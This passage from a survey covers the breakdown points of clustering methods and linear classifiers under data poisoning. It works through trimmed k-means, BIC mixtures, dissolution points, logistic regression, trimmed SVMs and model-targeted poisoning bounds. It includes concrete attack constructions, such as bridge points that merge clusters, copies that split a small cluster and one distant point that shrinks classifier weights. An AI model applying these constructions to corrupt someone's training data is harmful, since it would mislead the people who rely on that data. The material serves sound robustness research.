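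Gallegos and Ritter suggest running the method with several values of q and comparing the retained points' distances from their centres with those expected from normal clusters. They tried this on 16 clusters of 100 points in eight dimensions, with 176 outliers, about 10% of the data, in shells around the clusters. Trimming 10% gave the closest match, though the procedure tended to slightly underestimate the number of outliers. They add that their method works well when the outliers are scattered and not concentrated near one or a few points. An adversary would concentrate them, as in the ten-point example.

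Coretto and Hennig choose δ for RIMLE in a similar way, by picking the value that makes the distances within clusters look closest to normal. They compared several methods on 500 artificial points in 20 dimensions, of which 187 were noise and the rest belonged to five clusters. They gave TCLUST the noise share expected under their design, 33%, which an analyst would not normally know. TCLUST still misclassified 49% of the points and found none of the five clusters. RIMLE misclassified 8.8%. Its error rate stayed between 6.4% and 11% for any log δ from −53 to −36, but it did badly when log δ was far outside that range.

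Their second data set had two clusters and only two outliers among 100 points. TCLUST misclassified 15% of the points when trimming 6%, the level indicated by its diagnostic tool, and still misclassified 11% when trimming the correct 2%. RIMLE made no errors over a wide range of δ.

The comparison shows that knowing the right share to trim is not enough in high dimensions. It is weaker evidence that RIMLE is the better method, since its developers designed both data sets. In an earlier, larger simulation they ran, every method came first in at least one setting, although RIMLE with a data-driven δ did best overall. The noise in these tests was also random, so we can infer little about the worst case from the error rates.

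### Bounded centres do not mean surviving clusters

A much higher figure appears in Liu, Sun and Tan (2019), in *Robust convex clustering*, who prove a breakdown point of about one half without requiring separated clusters. In convex clustering, every data point xᵢ has its own centre uᵢ, and points whose centres coincide form a cluster. Their robust version minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ − uᵢ) + λ Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖,

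where the second sum runs over all pairs of points. The Huber loss ℓ is quadratic for small deviations and grows linearly, with slope τ, for large ones. The second term is the fusion penalty, which pulls centres together, and a larger λ gives fewer clusters.

Without the penalty, one outlier would pull its own centre to infinity, so the breakdown point would be 1/n. The penalty ties the outlier's centre to all the others. Liu and colleagues show that no centre can then go to infinity until at least half the points are bad, provided that all pairs have equal weight and τ√d is less than λ times n/2, rounded down.

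Under this condition, the method puts all the data in a single cluster, even when the data are clean and the groups are far apart. Moving every centre in a solution to the average of all the centres raises the loss by at most τ√d times the sum of the distances moved, and that sum is at most 2/n times the total distance between pairs of centres. The move also lowers the penalty by λ times that total distance. When τ√d < λn/2, the penalty falls by more than the loss can rise, so a solution with two or more distinct centres is never the best one. The bound of one half is therefore the familiar one for a robust estimate of a single centre.

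The method can find clusters when its settings are different. Liu and colleagues generated 50 points in two clusters, in 20 or 50 dimensions, and corrupted three or five by replacing a fifth of their coordinates with values between 10 and 20. Their method recovered both clusters perfectly in every reported case, while standard convex clustering put one outlier in its own cluster and all the other points in the second. But Liu and colleagues gave nearby pairs more weight than distant ones and chose λ to produce the true number of clusters, so the theorem as they prove it does not cover these results. The corrupted values were also moderate and random.

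Bounds on centres can miss the loss of a category in other methods too. In k-means, two neighbouring clusters can merge while every centre stays within the range of the clean data. Gallegos and Ritter's theorem for separated data likewise concerns the means. Its proof also shows that every cluster in the new solution contains at least one original point, but a cluster could lose nearly all its members and still meet that requirement.

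## Losing one cluster, and letting the number of clusters change

Bounds on cluster centres can miss the loss of a single category, so counting the poisoned examples needed to destroy one requires a criterion based on which points are grouped together. This criterion still applies when the number of clusters, k, changes, so it also covers methods that estimate k from the data. In a mixture model that estimates k, one poisoned example can still create a cluster, but destroying one usually takes many more.

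### When a cluster counts as lost

Hennig compares an original cluster C with a cluster D from the new result by the score

γ(C, D) = 2|C ∩ D| / (|C| + |D|),

where |C| is the number of points in C, and C ∩ D is the set of points that belong to both. The score is 0 if the two clusters share no points and 1 if they are identical. Only the original points count, so any poisoned members of D are left out first. C takes the score of its best match among the new clusters, and it is lost if that score is 2/3 or less. (The printed formula has a minimum where the text describes the most similar cluster, which requires a maximum.)

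| What happens to a cluster of ten points | Best score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three points leave and seven stay together | 14/17 ≈ 0.82 | Survives |
| It splits into two halves | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 | Lost |
| It merges with a cluster of four | 20/24 ≈ 0.83 | Survives |
| It merges with another cluster of ten | 20/30 ≈ 0.67 | Lost |

When the ten points merge with a cluster of four, the smaller cluster disappears because it scores only 8/18. A merger always destroys at least one cluster under this rule, because if two original clusters have the same best match, one of them makes up at most half of it and cannot score above 2/3. For the same reason, when the number of clusters drops from k to r, at least k − r of the originals are lost.

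The usual practice in robust statistics is to set the cutoff at the worst possible score, but in clustering that score depends on the data and the method. With twelve points, six of them in C, the worst case is six new pairs that each contain one member of C, which gives a score of 1/4. If the points lie on a line and the method can only form unbroken intervals, the worst score is 2/7. A cutoff as low as 1/4 would make some clusters indestructible by definition, because their scores could never fall that far.

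The most restrictive case is a data set that consists of C and one other point, with k = 2. The most damaging partition cuts C in half and puts the extra point with one half. The other half then scores exactly 2/3. So 2/3 is the lowest cutoff at which every cluster can be lost, at least if the method can produce any partition into the permitted number of clusters.

### The dissolution point and isolation robustness

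Hennig (2008) turned this idea into a measure for clustering methods in general in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*. It uses the Jaccard similarity, J = |C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|, which divides the number of shared points by the number of points in at least one of the two clusters. A cluster dissolves when no new cluster has a Jaccard similarity above 1/2 with it. Because γ = 2J/(1 + J), J = 1/2 corresponds to γ = 2/3, and the two rules always agree.

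The dissolution point of a cluster is the smallest share of added points, g/(n + g), that can dissolve it. Each cluster has its own dissolution point, so a few added points may dissolve one cluster in a data set while another survives almost any addition.

A clustering method has isolation robustness if an adversary with a limited number of points cannot join two clusters separated by a wide enough gap. García-Escudero and colleagues summarise the results on dissolution and isolation robustness. The positive results on dissolution all require well-clustered data.

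| Method | Can clusters resist dissolution? | Isolation robust? |
|---|---|---|
| k-means and PAM, fixed k | No | No |
| Single or complete linkage, stopped at a fixed number of clusters | No | No |
| Trimmed k-means, fixed k | Yes | No |
| Normal mixture with a noise level set in advance, fixed k | Yes | No |
| Normal mixture, k estimated | Yes | Yes |
| Single or complete linkage, stopped at a fixed distance | Yes | Yes |

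No method with fixed k is isolation robust, because k may be wrong for the data. Suppose 100 identical points lie at 0, another 100 at 10 and another 100 at 20.02, and the analyst sets k = 2. Ordinary k-means has to merge two of the groups, and it picks the merge that gives the smaller sum of squared distances to the cluster means. That sum is 5,000 for the left pair and 5,020 for the right pair, so it merges the left pair. If an adversary adds one point at 0, the sum for the left pair rises to 5,025, and k-means merges the right pair instead. Both original clusters then have a best score of exactly 2/3, so a single point has dissolved both. Multiplying all the distances by a million would not change this result. Trimming one point doesn't help either, because the added point is at the same location as 100 genuine ones.

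Linkage methods can stop at a fixed distance h instead of a fixed number of clusters, merging the closest clusters until all the remaining ones are more than h apart. A distant point then stays in its own cluster and doesn't affect the others. To join two clusters under single linkage, which measures the distance between their closest members, the adversary needs a chain of points with steps no longer than h. A chain of g points can bridge a gap of at most (g + 1)h. The number of points needed doesn't depend on the size of the clusters, so three points can join two clusters of ten or of a million if the gap is at most 4h.

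Estimating the number of clusters, k, does not by itself protect the clusters. A popular method is to choose the k with the highest average silhouette width, which compares each point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. García-Escudero and colleagues report that this method is not isolation robust. For example, suppose an adversary adds a distant seventh point to the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. Three clusters have an average silhouette width of about 0.74. With two clusters, the average approaches 0.86 as the added point moves farther away, because the six original points are much closer to one another than to the outlier. Once the added point is beyond about 55, the method chooses two clusters and merges the original groups.

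Hennig notes that these measures, like the ordinary breakdown point, do not rule out meaningless methods, such as one that splits the number line at 2.5 whatever the data.

### How BIC sets the price of a cluster

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids the problem with distant points because it charges a limited price for each new cluster. For a one-dimensional normal mixture with k components fitted to n points, the criterion is

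BIC(k) = 2Lₖ − (3k − 1) log n,

where Lₖ is the highest log-likelihood that k components can reach. Each component has a mean, a spread and a proportion, and one proportion is redundant because they sum to 1. The analyst chooses the k with the highest BIC. An extra component is therefore worth adding if it raises the log-likelihood by more than (3/2) log n.

When k is estimated, Hennig changes the definition of breakdown to allow the new result any number of additional clusters, with any parameters. Breakdown occurs only if one of the original components vanishes or if its mean or spread goes to infinity. This definition treats creating a false cluster as harmless, so the breakdown point does not measure how easily an adversary can create one.

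It takes one point. Consider again the 50 values, half around 0 and half around 5, with a minimum spread of 0.025. With an added point there are 51 values, and a third component has to raise the log-likelihood by (3/2) log 51, or about 5.9. Suppose that the new point lies z spreads from the centre of the nearer group, on the side away from the other group. If the two old components stay as they are, with spreads of exactly 1, there are two options:

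- The point joins the nearer component, which has a proportion of one half. It contributes about −1.61 − z²/2 to the log-likelihood.
- The point gets its own component, centred on it, with the minimum spread and a proportion of 1/51. It contributes about −1.16. The other proportions shrink slightly, which costs the 50 clean points 0.99 in total.

The new component therefore raises the log-likelihood by z²/2 − 0.54, which exceeds 5.9 when z is greater than about 3.6. This calculation ignores the small density that the farther component has at the added point. It also underrates the first option, because the nearer component could shift and widen to fit the point. Allowing for that raises the threshold to about 4.1, so a value slightly above 9 or slightly below −4 is enough to create a category with one member.

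The threshold depends only weakly on the analyst's settings and the size of the data set. In the simple calculation, raising the minimum spread from 0.025 to 1 raises the threshold from 3.6 to 4.5. With the original minimum spread and a million clean points, the threshold is 7.9. The adversary has to place the point farther away as the data set grows, but one point is still enough.

Hennig uses this kind of calculation to choose the minimum spread. He takes a normal sample, adds a point just extreme enough to count as an outlier, and sets the minimum so that one cluster and two have the same BIC. He then multiplies this minimum by the largest spread a cluster could plausibly have in the application, which is 5 in his examples. The analyst therefore partly decides how large a deviation must be to form a new cluster.

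The main alternative to BIC, Akaike's information criterion (AIC), subtracts 3 units of log-likelihood per component, regardless of the number of points. By the simple calculation, a point only 2.7 spreads from the center would create a new cluster. A clean normal sample of 50 values has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing such a point, so AIC can create clusters without an adversary. It has a known tendency to overestimate k in large samples.

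### Merging two clusters takes many more points

A distant point no longer forces two clean clusters to merge, since the method can give the point its own component for a fixed price. Hennig's Theorem 4.13 uses this to guarantee that g added points cannot break any of the k original clusters. The guarantee holds if, for every r < k,

Lₖ − Lᵣ > (5g/2) log(n + g) + (3/2)(k − r) log(n + g) + n log((n + g)/n).

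The left side is the fit the clean data would lose with only r clusters. The right side is the most the adversary could gain by forcing that loss. To derive the inequality, Hennig compares any solution that keeps only r of the old clusters with one that keeps all k and gives each added point its own component.

The g extra components add (3g/2) log(n + g) to the penalty. Each has a proportion of 1/(n + g), which lowers the log-likelihood by g log(n + g) in total. The first term is the sum of these two amounts. The second term is the penalty that the competing solution avoids by having fewer clusters. The last term is the drop in the clean points' log-likelihood when the proportions of their own components shrink. If the drop in fit is larger than the sum of these three terms, keeping the original clusters gives the better BIC, wherever the adversary puts the g points.

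For the 50 values, going from two clusters to one lowers the log-likelihood by about 20.1. The right side is 16.7 for one added point and 27.6 for two, so the theorem guarantees safety against only one.

The best attack Hennig found uses 13 points, equally spaced between 1.8 and 3.2. The left group ends at about 1.77 and the right one begins at about 3.23, so the new points fill the gap. Under BIC, the best fit is then one broad component for all 63 values, because adding a second no longer improves the log-likelihood by the 6.2 units needed to offset the penalty for its extra parameters. The smallest number of points that works is therefore between 2 and 13. Hennig suspected that fewer than 13 might be enough but did not find an arrangement that worked.

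The adversary has to spread the added points across the gap. If all 13 were at 2.5, the method could fit them very well with a narrow third component, and the two original clusters would survive. The spread-out points act as bridge points, which a filter for extreme values would miss.

Distant outliers can also destroy a cluster under BIC by raising the penalty for each component. If the outliers all lie at the same place, they need only one new component, but the penalty per component, (3/2) log(n + g), grows with their number, g. Once it exceeds 20.1, a second component for the clean data no longer improves the BIC score. With 50 clean points, this takes more than 650,000 outliers. If the groups were at 0 and 50, it would take around 10³⁸. This attack cannot work against AIC, because its penalty does not depend on the number of points.

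| Clean data (50 values) | Model | Additions needed according to the theorem | Smallest merging attack reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 around 0, 25 around 5 | Normal mixture | At least 2 | 13 |
| 25 around 0, 25 around 5 | t mixture, ν = 1 | At least 3 | None |
| 45 around 0, 5 around 5 | Normal mixture | At least 2 | 12 |
| 25 around 0, 25 around 50 | Normal mixture | At least 12 | None |
| 25 around 0, 25 around 50 | t mixture, ν = 1 | At least 13 | None |
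| Two very tight groups of 25, 100,000 apart | Normal mixture | At least 58 | None |

With fixed k, one distant point created a cluster and destroyed another in the same step. With BIC, destroying a cluster is harder than creating one. A new cluster has to improve the fit by more than a penalty that depends only on the logarithm of the number of points, and a single extreme value can make the improvement large enough. To remove an old cluster, the adversary has to cancel the evidence from all the clean points that support it, which grows in proportion to their number.

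For 5,000 values in the same arrangement as the 50, the theorem would guarantee safety against roughly 70 additions instead of one. Creating a cluster would still take only one added point, but that point would have to be about six spreads away instead of 3.6.

The guarantee here also keeps growing as two groups move farther apart, because a single normal component covering both fits worse and worse, and the model has no noise component to absorb one of them. With fixed k and a noise level set in advance, moving the groups farther apart eventually stopped helping.

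### Why the bound can exceed one half

In the last row of the table, the adversary has to add at least 58 points to 50 clean ones, so the breakdown point is at least 58/108, or about 54%. Even a majority of bad points may therefore be unable to destroy either cluster. The usual ceiling of one half, like the limit for fixed k, arises because a method cannot tell genuine points from a displaced copy. A method that estimates k can keep both the original and the copy instead of choosing between them.

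This works only when the adversary adds points. An adversary who can replace points can still overwrite the smallest cluster, so the replacement breakdown point still can't exceed that cluster's share of the data. The limit is one half for two groups of 25, however far apart they are, and 10% for the group of five among 50.

A merger caused by points in the gap may also not be a failure. Hennig argues that a sensible method should report fewer clusters when enough points fill the space between them. When he gave the same 63 values to a mixture of t distributions with ν = 1, BIC chose three clusters, the two old ones and a new one in the middle. He considers both answers acceptable, so he does not think such bounds should decide which of the two methods is better. He uses them to measure how stable the grouping in a particular data set is. That seems right if the 13 added values are accidental.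 But someone could also insert them to hide a real distinction. The category disappears either way, and the data alone cannot show whether the values were accidental or deliberate.

### Splitting a small cluster

An adversary can also destroy a category by breaking it up. Hennig's example has 45 values around 0 and five around 5, at roughly 4.0, 4.6, 5.0, 5.4 and 6.0. The adversary adds six points, two exact copies each of the smallest of these five values and the two largest. BIC now gives five clusters: the large group, three clusters of three identical values each, and the remaining two values. That pair is the best match for the original cluster of five, but it scores only 4/7, so the cluster is lost.

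The parameters show no breakdown. No mean or spread has gone to infinity, and the model still has a component near 0 and several near 5, so checking only for a component near each original centre would reveal no problem.

The attack works because a normal component at the minimum spread has a very high density at its centre, so giving a few identical values their own component can raise the log-likelihood by more than the penalty for adding it. If we keep the large group fixed, splitting the small one in this way raises the log-likelihood by about 23 compared with fitting it with one component, and the penalty for the three extra components is 18.1. With only one copy of each value, the gain would be about 15 and the penalty 17.9, so the cluster would stay whole. As with the other attacks on mixtures, the exact number of poisoned examples needed depends on the minimum spread.

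Moving the small group farther from the large one would not help, because the attack takes place entirely inside the small group. Making the small group larger would help, because the adversary has to detach at least half of a cluster's points to dissolve it. For a cluster of m points like this one, that takes about m copies if two are enough to detach each point. Hennig concludes that even a very well separated cluster cannot have an arbitrarily high breakdown point when we judge it by membership. Six additions split the cluster of five, while the smallest merging attack he reports on the same data took 12 additions.

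### When the method cannot open enough clusters

The guarantees for estimated k assume that the method can create as many clusters as it needs and that the fitting procedure finds the best solution. In Hennig's example, 900 of 1,000 points form three clear clusters and the other 100 are extremely scattered outliers, so the best solution has 103 clusters. The usual fitting algorithm is very slow with that many clusters, even in one dimension, and tends to stop at poor solutions. Analysts therefore set a much lower maximum number of clusters.

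Setting a maximum number of clusters brings back the weakness of fixed k, because scattered outliers can use up the spare clusters and force real ones to merge. An analyst who expects such outliers would do better to trim points or set a noise level in advance.

The software also has to allow clusters of one point. In 2004, Hennig found that the two leading programs for mixture models, MCLUST and EMMIX, did not let users set a minimum spread. MCLUST stopped with an error when a component shrank onto a single point. EMMIX reported such solutions but favoured others. He judged both programs essentially non-robust as they stood, although the theory was favourable when the number of clusters is estimated.

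Estimating k has another problem, which gets worse with more clean data. Real clusters are never perfectly normal, and a mixture can approximate almost any shape by combining several components. In his 2023 article, Hennig points out that BIC will split even a slightly non-normal cluster if there are enough points, and that the estimated number of clusters may grow without limit. An analyst who reads each component as a category will then find false categories in unpoisoned data. Some statisticians merge components afterwards, but they first have to decide how far apart two components must be to count as separate clusters.

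### A group of outliers or a real cluster

The dissolution point counts only losses. An adversary who adds a hundred false clusters and leaves the real ones intact has not dissolved anything. As of 2023, Hennig knew of no formal robustness property that requires a method both to estimate k and to identify outliers. To count the poisoned examples needed to create a false category, we would first have to say what makes a category false. Hennig considers several possible criteria, none of which works in general:

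- **Size.** Groups below a minimum size could count as outliers, but the data do not supply the minimum.
- **Density.** Points in sparse regions could count as outliers. This would also exclude widely spread normal components, which analysts usually read as clusters.
- **Shape.** Groups that are not normally distributed could count as outliers. But nobody can judge the shape of a very small group, and no real cluster fits the model exactly.
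- **Distance.** Outliers could be groups that lie farther from the clusters than the clusters lie from one another. Yet analysts normally take wide separation as a sign of a good cluster.

A method can also do without a definition and let every unusual point form its own cluster, as BIC does. This protects the existing clusters, but Hennig warns that interpreting the extra ones as meaningful can be misleading.

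García-Escudero and colleagues give a real example in which the distinction matters. The data are six measurements on each of 200 old Swiss banknotes, half genuine and half counterfeit. They ran TCLUST with two clusters and trimmed 8% of the notes. One cluster contained most of the genuine notes and the other most of the forgeries. The trimmed notes included 15 forgeries with a clearly different pattern, which earlier researchers had described. These 15 are outliers for someone separating real notes from forgeries, but an investigator looking for a second forger would call them a cluster.

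Hennig argues that the analyst has to make this decision, using knowledge of the subject, before the problem is well defined. Software that seems to need no such choice has one built in. In the method of Coretto and Hennig, for example, the noise level determines which small or diffuse groups count as noise. Hennig finds a minimum cluster size the easiest of these settings to interpret.

A minimum cluster size also changes how many poisoned examples an adversary needs. If the analyst accepts only clusters of at least 20 points, one distant value can no longer create a category, but 20 values close together can. The analyst will also miss real clusters with fewer than 20 members, even in clean data.

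If the minimum cluster size is a share of the data, an adversary can also destroy a category by adding points to other clusters. Hennig describes a procedure in which the analyst sets the smallest percentage of points that justifies adding a cluster. Suppose this is 5%, and a real cluster has 52 members among 1,000 points. An adversary who adds 41 points to the other clusters reduces its share to just under 5%, and the procedure could then treat all 52 members as noise. The added points don't have to be extreme or near the cluster they remove.

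## How many points break a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, for each input x, where w holds one weight per feature and b is the intercept. It predicts one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A cluster centre that goes to infinity has clearly failed, but a classifier whose weights go to infinity may still work. Multiplying w and b by a million changes no predictions, because every score keeps its sign. If the weights shrink to zero instead, every parameter is finite, but the classifier has lost a category because all inputs get the same score and therefore the same label.

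### Logistic regression fails towards zero

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), that the input has label 1. Fitting finds the w and b that make the training labels most probable. The loss on each training point is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its label. For a point far on the wrong side of the boundary, the loss is roughly the size of its score, so it has no upper limit.

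Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* that added points cannot make the logistic regression estimate infinite if the clean classes overlap. A model with all parameters at zero gives every label a probability of one half, so its total log loss on n clean and g added points is (n + g) log 2. Because the clean classes overlap, any boundary leaves at least one clean point on the wrong side. If the weights are large enough, the loss on that point alone exceeds the all-zero model's total loss, so those weights cannot be the maximum likelihood estimate.

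When the clean classes do not overlap, the classifier makes no training errors, and the estimate is infinite even without an adversary because larger weights always fit better. When the classes do overlap, an adversary can produce the same situation by replacing the points in the overlap. Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Andreas Christmann that the number of replacements needed is the same for every sensible method. That number therefore cannot be used to tell which methods are robust.

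They count an estimate as broken if its weights go either to infinity or to zero. With d features, they show that 2d added points are always enough to drive the weights to zero, so the breakdown point is at most

2d/(n + 2d).

The adversary picks one very distant position along each feature's axis and puts two points there, one with each label. If the classifier's boundary is far from at least one of these pairs, it badly misclassifies one point in that pair. If the boundary passes close to all the pairs, it is far from the clean data, so all the clean points fall on the same side and those with the other label are badly misclassified. Either way, the all-zero model has a lower loss unless the classifier's weights are tiny.

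An adversary who knows the clean data can break a linear classifier with one point. Because the log-likelihood is concave, a model can fit the clean data better than a constant prediction only if its score rises in the direction from the mean of the clean points labelled 0 to the mean of those labelled 1. The adversary adds a point labelled 1 very far away in the opposite direction. Any such model gives that point a very negative score, and raising the intercept to compensate would misclassify all the clean points labelled 0. The breakdown point is therefore 1/(n + 1), as for k-means.

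Croux and colleagues show the effect on a real dataset of 39 observations, in which the volume and rate of a breath predict whether blood vessels in the skin constrict. The weights fitted to the clean data are 5.22 and 4.63. Adding one point with label 1 and very low values of both features pushed the weights towards zero and reduced the share of correct classifications to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. An equally extreme point on the correct side of the boundary had almost no effect. The failure is hard to notice because standard errors become very large when the weights go to infinity, but not when they shrink to zero.

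Shrunken weights can also hide which features matter. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2011) combined one relevant feature with 999 irrelevant ones and added five or ten outliers. The relevant feature's weight shrank to the level of the noise, so a method that keeps only features with sizeable weights could miss it. When Chi and Scott replaced the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the label and the predicted probability, which is at most 1 per point, the outliers made almost no difference.

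Outliers can shrink a linear classifier's weights much more than they reduce its accuracy. Croux and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 100 points and added 11 mislabelled outliers to each. The weights shrank by more than 80% on average, but the share of correct classifications fell only from 63.8% to 59.4%. Removing points far from the bulk of the data before fitting kept accuracy at 63.5%.

Zhao, Yu and Liu describe a more general criterion from Genton and Lucas that covers both kinds of failure. Under this criterion, an estimate is broken when the remaining clean points no longer affect it. Zhao and colleagues also note that there has been little research on breakdown points in classification.

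### A support vector machine that ignores its worst points

A support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary that leaves a wide gap between the classes. With labels +1 and −1, the margin of a training point is its label times its score, so it is negative for a misclassified point. The hinge loss is zero if the margin reaches a threshold and otherwise equals the shortfall. Like the logistic loss, it has no upper limit, so one distant mislabelled point can dominate the fit.

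Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, apply trimming to this problem. Their method sorts the n training points from the smallest margin to the largest and ignores the first μn. It then minimises

½‖w‖² − (1/n) · (sum of the margins ranked μn + 1 to νn).

The analyst chooses both shares, μ and ν, with ν larger than μ. At least (ν − μ)n points help to determine the boundary.

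Let r be the smaller class's share of the clean data, and suppose that μ is less than r/2. Kanamori and colleagues prove that an adversary who replaces μn points cannot drive the weights to infinity if

ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ),

and can do so if this condition fails. For some data sets, μn + 1 replacements are enough even when it holds, so μ is the best possible guarantee. They define the breakdown point as the largest share that the method tolerates, which makes it exactly μ.

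The condition comes from counting points in the smaller class. An adversary who replaces μn of its members leaves (r − μ)n genuine ones. In the worst case, the method discards another μn genuine members instead of the outliers, leaving (r − 2μ)n. The fitted weights are proportional to the gap between two weighted averages, one for each class. Each average must include at least (ν − μ)n/2 points. If enough genuine points remain to form such an average, the gap is bounded. If not, every such average includes an outlier, which can be arbitrarily far away.

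The intercept must also stay bounded, because a huge intercept gives every input the same label. The theorem guarantees this for a linear classifier if ν − μ is also greater than 2μ. Both conditions can hold only if μ is less than r/3.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 200 of them in the smaller class, so r = 0.2. With μ = 0.05, the method ignores 50 points, and ν − μ must lie between 0.1 and 0.2. With ν = 0.2, for example, 50 replacements could not break the classifier. With μ = 0.08, the weights can still be safe against 80 replacements, but the guarantee for the intercept covers at most 39. The best choice is μ = 0.066, which protects the weights and the intercept against 66 replacements, about a third of the smaller class.

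Some SVMs draw curved boundaries by comparing inputs with a similarity function called a kernel. If the kernel is bounded, as the common Gaussian kernel is, a distant outlier's influence on the score is also bounded, and the intercept needs no separate condition.

| Size of the smaller class, out of 1,000 | Replacements tolerated, linear classifier | Replacements tolerated, bounded kernel |
|---|---|---|
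| 500 | 166 | 249 |
| 200 | 66 | 99 |
| 20 | 6 | 9 |

The theorem gives only lower bounds for linear classifiers, so the true values may be higher. To reach the maximum with a bounded kernel, the analyst has to set ν so close to μ that only about three margins enter the sum.

In practice the analyst sees only the poisoned data and does not know r. Kanamori and colleagues show that if the smaller class makes up a share r′ of the poisoned data, its share of the clean data could be as low as 2r′/3. An analyst who sees 150 examples of a class should therefore choose settings that are safe for 100.

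A bounded classifier could still have zero weights, but trimming also limits this risk. Trimming discards the points whose removal leaves the largest gap between the two averages. Removing exactly the outliers is one possible choice, so if the clean classes are separated under the same settings, the gap in the poisoned data is at least as large as in the clean data. This does not limit the number of wrong predictions, since the boundary could still tilt.

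Kanamori and colleagues tested the condition on 200 points arranged in two spirals, replacing some points of one class with random outliers. With a Gaussian kernel, the weights became large when the settings violated the condition, and the worst test error approached 50%. The theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the best solution, but in practice it may not, as with trimmed k-means.

### What a chosen classifier costs

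Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, give a lower bound on the number of points an adversary must add to produce a chosen target classifier, such as one that assigns the wrong label to a whole group. They derive the bound by comparing the target classifier, θₚ, with any other classifier, θ.

The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so it produces the adversary's target only if no rival has a lower loss. A rival may have a lower loss than the target on the clean data, and the poisoned points have to make up the difference. Each poisoned point reduces this gap by the amount that the rival's loss exceeds the target's on that point. If the gap is 300 and the rival's loss can exceed the target's by at most 3 on any point, the adversary needs at least 100 points. Hennig's theorem for mixtures with an estimated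 number of clusters involves the same comparison between the clean evidence and the adversary's possible gain.

Most learners also add a penalty, R, for large weights, multiplied by a constant C. With n clean points, the number of poisoned points is then at least

[L(θₚ) − L(θ) + nC(R(θₚ) − R(θ))] / [D + C(R(θ) − R(θₚ))],

where L is the total loss on the clean data and D is the largest difference in loss on a single permitted point. Any rival gives a valid bound, so one can try many and keep the highest.

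The attack by Suya and colleagues uses the same comparison. It trains a classifier on the current data, finds the point where that classifier's loss exceeds the target classifier's by the most, adds this point, and repeats. They prove that the trained classifier converges to the target if the loss is convex and some training set can produce the target, which is harder to establish for neural networks.

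The experiments tested linear SVMs on three data sets. Adult contains census records, and the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. MNIST 1–7 contains handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish contains images of dogs and fish. For Adult, the adversary wanted the classifier to label everyone in a chosen cluster of low earners as high earners. For the other two, the adversary aimed for a given overall error rate.

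| Data set (clean training points) | Adversary's aim | Lower bound | Points used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (15,682) | Mislabel cluster 0 | 1,667 | 1,866 |
| Adult (15,682) | Mislabel cluster 1 | 1,831 | 2,097 |
| MNIST 1–7 (13,007) | 5% error | 874 | 1,737 |
| MNIST 1–7 (13,007) | 15% error | 4,904 | 6,192 |
| Dogfish (1,800) | 10% error | 15 | 32 |
| Dogfish (1,800) | 30% error | 83 | 169 |

On Adult, the attack used 12–15% more points than the bound, so it was close to optimal for producing those classifiers. On Dogfish, it used about twice the bound. Suya and colleagues give no bounds for logistic regression because they could not calculate D exactly.

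Each of these bounds applies to a particular classifier, and another classifier may achieve the same aim with fewer points. After about 1,260 added points, the SVM already classified only 0.7% of cluster 1 correctly, although the bound for the final classifier requires 1,831 points. Finding the smallest number of points that destroys a category would require a bound that covers every classifier that misclassifies it.

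### Why some data sets resist

The table shows large differences between data sets. It took 32 points, or 1.8% of the clean total, to reach about 10% error on Dogfish, but 1,737 points, or 13%, to reach about 5% on MNIST 1–7. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, explain such differences by three quantities, all measured along the direction of the clean classifier's weights:

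- the distance between the means of the two classes,
- the spread within the classes,
- the width of the region in which the adversary may place points.

They prove that no attack can raise the error rate above

L + ε · ℓ(S),

where L is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, ε is the number of poisoned points per clean point, S is the width of the permitted region, and ℓ(S) is the loss on a point misclassified by that much. For the hinge loss, ℓ(S) is 1 + S. The proof is another comparison of losses. The learner could always keep the clean classifier, so the poisoned one cannot have a higher total loss, and the error rate is never higher than the average hinge loss.

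Well-separated classes with little spread make L small. With L = 0.05 and 3% poisoning, the error can't exceed 14% if S = 2, but for S = 20 the limit is 68%, which is no protection. The same inequality implies that to reach an error rate E on a large data set of n points, the adversary needs at least n(E − L)/(1 + S) poisoned points. With n = 10,000, L = 0.05 and S = 2, an error rate of 20% takes at least 500. As with k-means, the number needed grows in proportion to the data only if the adversary's points must stay within a fixed region.

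Suya and colleagues also found the best possible attack on a simple one-feature classifier that can choose only its threshold and which side is positive. They assumed two equally common classes, normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The best attack places every poisoned point at one of the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong label for that end. A small number of points moves the threshold, while a larger number can make the classifier swap the two sides and get most inputs wrong. If the class means are four standard deviations apart, the swap raises the error rate from 2.3% to 97.7%. Greater separation makes the swap harder to achieve but more damaging.

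To test whether the three quantities matter on real data, they ran the strongest known attacks on linear SVMs, adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Data set | Clean error (%) | Increase (percentage points) | Class distance / spread | Class distance / permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
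| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Enron is a collection of emails for training spam filters. The filtered version leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary. This almost eliminates errors on clean data but does not make the data more resistant to poisoning, so a low clean error rate is not a sign of safety. On the Adult dataset, the classifier makes many errors on clean data, but poisoning adds few more.

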